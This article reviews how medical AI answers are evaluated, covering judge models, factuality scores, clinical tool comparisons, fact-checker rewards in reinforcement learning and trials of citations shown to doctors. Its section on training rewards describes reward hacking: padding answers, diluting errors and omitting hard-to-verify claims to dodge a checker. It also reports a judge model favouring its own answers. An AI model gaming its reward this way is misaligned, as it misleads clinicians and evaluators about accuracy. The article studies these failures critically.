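Two physicians agreed with Sonnet, calling the answer safe in all 46 cases they could judge where only GPT-5.4-nano had called it unsafe. (Afrasyab discarded the ratings for this set from a third physician, who gave near-identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers.) In a separate sample chosen to include more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but its specificity was only 55%.

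With those figures, the correction formula gives the cautious answers an error rate below zero, which is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 55% would flag 45% of answers even if every one were safe, but this judge flagged only 24.7% of the cautious answers. Its specificity must have been higher on those answers than in the physicians' sample, so an evaluator can't assume that a specificity measured on one set of answers holds for another.

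The gap between the two judges also varied by the model being judged. GPT-5.4-nano rated Gemini 3.5 Flash's responses unsafe 54 percentage points more often than Sonnet did, but the difference was only about 5 points for Grok 4.3. Much of the apparent safety gap between Gemini and Grok therefore came from the choice of judge.

The measure also counted a refusal to answer as safe, so a developer who looked only at the safety score would have missed a drop in correct diagnoses. On 330 cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the cautious prompt lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5's share fell by only 2 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 75% to 17%. The exact figures are provisional because another language model marked the diagnoses and no physician checked its marking.

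### Why short, vague answers score well

Similarly, a support rate can favor a vague answer over a useful one. Suppose one chatbot tells the doctor of the 82-year-old woman, "Anticoagulants lower stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. They can cause bleeding. The dose depends on the patient." All three claims pass, so the answer scores 100%. Another chatbot gives the correct 2.5 mg dose, explains the rule and lists the interactions to check, but gets the year of a trial wrong. If nine of its ten claims pass, it scores 90%, even though only its answer helps the doctor prescribe.

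SAFE, the pipeline that added web search to *FActScore*'s method, deals with this by also rewarding length up to a point. The evaluator picks *K*, the number of supported facts a good answer should contain. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by *K*, capped at 1, and the final score is the F1 of this recall and the support rate. With *K* = 9, the vague answer falls to 50% and the detailed one scores 95%. However, any nine supported facts earn full recall, so a chatbot could still pad the vague answer until it scores 100% without naming a dose.

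Evaluators can close that loophole by specifying which facts an answer needs. In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) took these facts from expert guidelines. They had 17 AI systems write a guideline for each of 50 types of tumour, then compared the results with the matching entries in the World Health Organization's tumour classification. A language model split both texts into claims and matched them by meaning. Coverage is the share of the experts' claims that appear in the system's text. The pipeline merges repeated claims so that a system can't get credit for the same one twice.

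They also measured what they call "factual consistency", using the pages that each system cited. Here are five of the 17 systems:

| System | Coverage | "Factual consistency" |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-v1.5-pro | 45.2% | 96.0% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 44.4% | 90.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5-Agent | 41.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.3% | 69.3% |
| Baichuan-M3-Plus | 28.3% | 97.1% |

An evaluator who looked only at citations would have ranked Baichuan-M3-Plus first of the 17 systems because it had the highest consistency, but it had the second-lowest coverage.

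The consistency measure is also weaker than its name suggests, because it only tests whether a cited page opens and covers the same or a closely related topic. A page stating that the woman should take 2.5 mg would count in favour of a claim that she should take 5 mg. Claims without a usable link don't count, so a system could raise its score by citing sources only for its safest statements.

A third measure, for the quality of the search, is even easier to exploit. It gives 60% of the marks for finding the experts' references and 40% for the number of references listed, whether or not they match the experts'. A system that listed enough irrelevant papers would score 0.40, a higher score than 12 of the 17 systems achieved.

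Coverage is an incomplete measure too. False claims don't lower it, and a correct recommendation from a newer trial gets no credit if the experts didn't mention it. On average, the systems covered only 19.2% of the treatment claims, but this is weak evidence about treatment advice because the reference books are about classifying and diagnosing tumours, and none of the benchmark's 20 section types is devoted to treatment.

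### How studies define and report their measures

Loose definitions are common in this field. Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of health-care systems that retrieve evidence before answering. Their review, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in August 2026, found that studies defined and reported their measures inconsistently. It counted how many reported each kind of test:

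| Reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| A separate test of the search | 47 of 157 (30%) |
| Whether answers were faithful to the evidence | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| Fine-grained checks of the evidence | 22 of 157 (14%) |
| A formal safety evaluation | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| Agreement between human raters | 26 of the 94 that used them (28%) |
| Measures to limit a judge model's bias | 15 of the 41 that used one (37%) |

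The last row concerns simple precautions. Li and colleagues list several, including shuffling the order of answers, hiding which model wrote them, controlling their length and repeating the judgement. Most studies that used a judge model reported none of these precautions. Only 17 of the 157 studies tested a system in or near real clinical work.

Few readers could apply the correction formula to these studies, because it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the same kind of answers. A study that doesn't report how well its raters agreed probably won't report those figures either.

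### Do tools with citations give better answers?

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are built to answer doctors from medical sources, so one might expect them to beat general chatbots. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, in which they did worse on all three tests. The scores are in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and a news report by Dennstädt, in *Medicine*:

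| System | Exam-style questions (500) | HealthBench (500, out of 100) | Doctors' real questions (100, out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

HealthBench is a set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. For the real questions, twelve physicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system wrote them. Their safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems. But Dennstädt reports that their comments often mentioned incomplete content and safety-relevant omissions in OpenEvidence's answers. An answer can have good citations and still have these problems. UpToDate's tool refused 19%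 of the real questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute the study caused. Peer reviewers had pointed out that general models may have trained on the answers to the public tests, so the researchers added the real questions. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The lead researcher, Eric Oermann, stands by the results and said the team disclosed relevant interests as required.

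A second study that month found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate, and it led GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five qualities rated. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it.

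Each side did better on questions from its own users. The NYU questions came from doctors using a GPT model at the hospital, and the other study's came from OpenEvidence. The source of the questions can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also won on HealthBench questions in the second study after losing badly on HealthBench in the first. Both the model versions and the grading method had changed between the studies. Three AI models graded the first set against fixed criteria, while physicians chose between pairs of answers in the second.

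Feng and colleagues also had language models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally ranked OpenEvidence first but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the models' rankings didn't help, since the combined rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07).

Physicians have biases too. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, so physicians may reward padding that doesn't count toward a support rate. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was on source quality, but the physicians saw the answers without citations, so they must have judged the sources by how the answers read.

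The *Nature Medicine* results are a good reason not to treat a list of real references as a sign that the advice is more accurate or complete than a general chatbot's. Neither study shows that citations make answers worse, though. Citations also let a doctor look something up, a benefit that exam scores don't measure.

### Using a fact checker as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring used to train the medical model *Baichuan-M3* includes its search-based fact checker. Its developers had trained an earlier model on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Once that model met the common criteria, it tended to gain further points by adding rarer clinical details, which carried a higher risk of error.

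GPT-5 was too slow to split answers into claims during training, so a model with eight billion parameters, trained to imitate it, did this instead. The smaller model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, and the rest went unchecked. A search agent then labelled each extracted claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Reusing stored verdicts cut the number of searches by about 85%.

The simplest reward subtracts a penalty for the share of claims that fail the check. A model can exploit this by adding true but unimportant statements to dilute the errors, or by writing less.

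To reduce dilution, the pipeline merges claims with similar meanings and weights each remaining claim by its highest embedding similarity to any sentence in the answer. The team also relies on this step to reduce the noise from stored verdicts, including ones that confuse two doses. It's hard to see how it would, because the step doesn't compare numbers and could itself merge claims that give different doses. Similarity also doesn't measure danger, so a wrong dose in the middle of a long sentence could count for less than a harmless fact in its own sentence.

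To stop the model from writing less, the pipeline applies the penalty only to answers that already meet most of the rubric:

reward = task score − *λ* × weighted share of claims refuted or uncertain

*λ* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−50 × (task score − 0.85)))

The task score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer meets the rubric. At a score of 0.75, *λ* is below 0.01, so errors incur almost no penalty. At 0.95, *λ* is above 0.99, so nearly the full penalty applies.

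The table compares the model with a version trained without the fact checker:

| | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fact checker | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the fact checker | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

The share of refuted claims fell by nearly half, while the HealthBench score dropped by about one point. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced errors about as much as the adjustable one but severely lowered the HealthBench score, so the adjustable penalty was the better choice.

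### What the model may learn instead

The team measured the improvement with much the same pipeline that had supplied the reward. For the final test they used GPT-5 to split the answers and ran fresh searches, which removes some of the shortcuts. But neither the training reward nor the final test would have caught an error that this kind of search can't detect.

In a hypothetical example with no false alarms, a model makes 10 errors per 100 claims, and the checker catches 4.6 of them. Training removes half of the errors the checker can catch and none of the others. The flagged rate falls by half, from 4.6% to 2.3%, but the true error rate falls by less than a quarter, from 10% to 7.7%. The checker's sensitivity also drops from 46% to 30%, because errors it can't catch now make up a larger share of the total. Correcting the new score with the old sensitivity would underestimate the true error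 rate.

The reward also penalizes "uncertain" claims as heavily as refuted ones. A model can avoid the penalty by leaving out anything a search is unlikely to confirm, including true statements about rare diseases and honest descriptions of untested treatments. Baichuan-M3-Plus's low coverage in *MedProbeBench* is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the benchmark didn't test the effect of training, and the earlier Baichuan-M2-Plus didn't have high coverage either (33.8%).

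The adjustable penalty can also give a higher reward to an answer that is less complete and equally inaccurate. Suppose that 20% of the weighted claims in an answer fail. The reward is about 0.75 if the task score is 0.95, but about 0.78 if the task score is 0.80, because the penalty hardly applies at the lower score. By the formula, this can happen whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims fail, though there is no evidence that the model learned to exploit this.

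The team already has a way to find such tricks in its rubrics. A model searches high-scoring answers for hidden flaws and drafts new criteria, and human experts decide which to adopt. Physicians could test the fact checker in a similar way, by looking for errors among the claims it accepted before and after training. If the checker flagged fewer claims after training but missed just as many errors, the developers would know that the model had learned to avoid the checker's objections without correcting the errors the checker misses.

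## Do clinicians make better decisions when answers come with checked evidence?

A pipeline's accurate verdicts may still not help patients, because a doctor has to decide what to do with them. Researchers have measured whether showing evidence makes doctors trust an answer more, notice more wrong answers, and make better final decisions. Doctors can trust answers more while noticing fewer wrong ones and making worse decisions. Suppose a pipeline puts a tick beside the true statements in the apixaban answer about the drug's benefit, the standard dose and the patient's weight. A doctor who sees those ticks might read the last sentence less carefully and prescribe the wrong dose.

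### Trust

Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial as evidence that doctors would value a pipeline like theirs. The trial, reported in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians on AI recommendations for cancer treatment. The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% when the recommendations were split into claims with links to guidelines.

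The trial measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the ratings. Splitting and linking the claims gave a *d* of 0.94, while more traditional ways of explaining an AI's advice gave 0.25 to 0.50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a fact-checked recommendation is higher than a random baseline rating about 75% of the time, compared with 57% to 64% for the traditional explanations and 50% if there were no effect.

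The trial's abstract doesn't report wrong recommendations separately, so the headline figures don't show whether trust rose for those too. If most of the recommendations were right, trust of 26.9% was too low and the increase was an improvement. If trust rose just as much for the wrong ones, the links also made bad advice more persuasive. Six of the trial's 11 authors also worked on the Munich pipeline, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the trial.

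*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), a smaller trial, compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows the source text beside its references. Thirty urologists assessed both chatbots on ten cancer cases and trusted UroBot more. But they also rated its recommendations correct more often (73% compared with 50%), so they may have trusted it because its answers were better. The visible sources may also have made the answers look better, since the same urologists judged both trust and correctness.

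In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave non-experts chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants reported more trust when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

Doctors don't seem to rate advice lower because it comes from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-written consultation advice as highly as a specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed it came from. That was sensible if the two kinds of advice were equally good, but similar average rates don't show whether the doctors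 adopted bad advice as readily as good advice, which would be a problem.

### Noticing wrong answers

NEJM Clinician describes a trial that tested whether doctors notice errors in AI suggestions. After a 20-hour course on AI, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into GPT-4o's suggestions. Despite the course, that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

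Explanations haven't reliably helped clinicians judge AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, describes two studies from 2023. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that physicians agreed with a diagnosis more often when a language model had explained it, even though the explanations contained errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which draws on a wider set of studies, similarly concludes that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but doesn't necessarily help them tell whether the advice is correct.

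In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

Information about how well a system works may reassure doctors without informing them. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated trial and predictions from a model. Physicians thought the system was more reliable after reading about the model's quality, but most couldn't describe the validation they had just read about. A pipeline's note on which databases it searched might have the same effect.

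### A test with citations

Those experiments mostly tested bare advice or explanations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations, using a system called CORA that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before it answers. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology, from 21 countries, each went through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

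1. Choose an answer unaided.
2. Look at CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rate whether each passage supports the answer.
3. Keep the first answer or change it.

Physicians' accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first and the other was wrong.

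| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA gave a wrong answer and none of its passages seemed to support that answer, nearly every physician kept the right one. When a passage did seem to support the wrong answer, about two thirds of physicians gave up the right one.

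Some of those physicians may have read the passage correctly, because a passage can support a wrong answer if it is out of date or about different patients. Others probably mistook a passage about the right disease or drug for one that settled the question. Chanda and colleagues think such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

The 35% is a rough figure because it comes from 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The physicians also decided which passages were supportive. A physician who already doubted their first answer might have found CORA's passage convincing and switched, even if the passage didn't cause the switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show what the citations added.

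Physicians in the study probably looked harder at the sources than they would at work, because they had to rate every passage and the system highlighted the relevant sentences. The system also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. A doctor in a clinic can skip the passages and will see the name of a respected journal beside the answer, which may make the doctor even more likely to accept a wrong answer.

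### Better decisions on average

Accuracy improved overall because CORA was usually right. The study's counts imply that CORA answered correctly in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians who read its citations and decided for themselves were correct 82.6% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

The disagreements in the table show the same pattern. When a passage seemed to support CORA, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%), while physicians ended up right in 101 (70%). When no passage did, CORA was right in 50 of 75 (67%) and physicians in 40 (53%). So a passage that seemed supportive was evidence that CORA was right, and physicians, if anything, switched to its answer too rarely. But physicians can only do better than CORA by catching its errors, and they rarely did so when a citation seemed to support it.

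The same numbers give a rough idea of how accurate such a system has to be. Take the disagreements in which a passage seems supportive, and let *q* be the share in which the system is right:

accuracy if the physician ignores the system = 1 − *q*

accuracy if the physician reads it = 0.77*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*)

Reading it helps when *q* is above about 0.46, and in the study *q* was 0.84. On harder questions, such as what to do for a patient whom no guideline covers, *q* could fall below 0.46 while the citations look just as convincing. The calculation treats every error as equally serious and assumes that physicians would switch as often as they did in the study.

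The best-known trial of treatment decisions suggests that much of the benefit of using a language model doesn't depend on citations. NEJM Clinician reports that researchers gave 92 physicians five complex cases and randomised them to use conventional resources, such as UpToDate and Google, alone or with GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 made significantly better management decisions. According to *AI Consilium*, they also took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone.

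### How doctors check answers in practice

For *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed eight Dutch and seven US primary-care physicians in the first half of 2025, all of whom had used language models at work. The physicians described rereading answers, comparing them with what they already knew, and challenging the model with more questions. One Dutch doctor said that to recognise a strange answer "you have to use your own gut".

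Some also looked at the sources. Another Dutch doctor preferred Perplexity because it lists them, and he became suspicious of an answer if it cited a site he considered unreliable. This tests the source's reputation but doesn't show whether the page says what the answer claims. A third doctor, who had no idea what was wrong with a very sick patient, asked a model, which suggested a rare disease. He then looked it up in his own reference book. This was probably the best check of the three, because the evidence came from outside the tool.

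A US doctor worried that colleagues would miss bad recommendations once accepting them had become a habit. The interviews can't show how common that is, because the sample was small, a third of the participants had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, and the doctors were describing their own behaviour. None of the experiments above measured how often doctors open a citation during ordinary work.

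Gut feeling depends on what the doctor already knows, and many of the questions in the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence fell outside the doctor's own field. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that this was one of its two main findings. A cardiologist who reads "5 mg twice daily" for a woman of 82 who weighs 55 kg will probably remember the dosing rule, but a dermatologist may not know there is one. The cited passage confirms the standard dose and nothing on the screen mentions an exception, so the dermatologist would have to look for a passage the system didn't show to catch the error.

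The physicians in CORA all answered questions in their own field. Doctors working outside theirs may be even worse at rejecting a wrong answer that comes with a convincing citation. But they will also make more mistakes unaided, so a good system would have more to correct and could help them more on average.

### Is it worth showing the evidence?

The main argument for showing the evidence is that it lets people trace errors. If each claim links to a passage, a doctor who doubts a dose can read that passage instead of the whole guideline, and a developer can see whether a mistake came from the search, the guideline or the model. Vladika and colleagues add that medical chatbots that use retrieval may count as Class IIa medical devices under European law, and such devices are expected to be traceable.

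Checked evidence could plausibly help clinicians review answers faster, but the support for this is weak. Physicians in the interviews said that AI tools saved them time searching for research, but none of these studies timed how long it took to check an answer.

However, citations can make an answer seem more authoritative than it is. In the experiments, random citations raised trust among non-experts, and citations that seemed to support the answer were associated with bad decisions among dermatologists. These findings give some support to the *JAMA* editorial's warning about relying on references.

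On balance, developers should show the evidence, but they shouldn't count on it to make doctors catch errors. If the sources were hidden, doctors couldn't check them and would lose a useful signal of whether the answer is right. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them judged that a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The case for showing evidence is weaker for strong models, which gain less from the sources. Adding CORA's search raised Gemma 3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 8.6 points but GPT-5's by only 0.3, from 92.7% to 93.0%. With a model like GPT-5, most of the benefit of citations would have to come from doctors using them to catch the remaining errors, which doctors in these experiments did badly.

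Better displays might help. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when the search went poorly, show whether a passage proves the answer or only matches its subject, and require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. For the apixaban answer, a display could put "dose for this patient: not confirmed" above the three ticks. A pipeline could supply these warnings, but it would falsely reassure doctors about the errors it misses.

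A proper test would vary the answers and the evidence separately. Chanda and colleagues propose presenting right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, and with no passages. Another group could see a pipeline's actual verdicts, including its mistakes. Researchers would need to report results separately for cases where the system was wrong, because an overall average can hide them.

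### What about patients?

No trial appears to have measured whether patients do better when their doctors see checked evidence. The experiments described here used written cases and exam-style questions. Jena told Harvard Medical School that little is known so far about how doctors' use of AI affects patients, and Spichak reports that independent evaluations and real-world data on the question are both lacking.

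Such a trial would need to be very large if it counted only serious harm. As an invented example, suppose that 4% of patients on apixaban get the wrong dose, that a better display halves this to 2%, and that the wrong dose raises the yearly risk of a serious bleed from 3% to 4%. The display would then lower the yearly risk of a serious bleed across all patients by 0.02 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb for sample size, detecting that would take more than 11 million patients in each group. Detecting the drop in wrong doses would take about 1,200 in each group, and a hospital could count wrong doses from its ordinary prescribing records.
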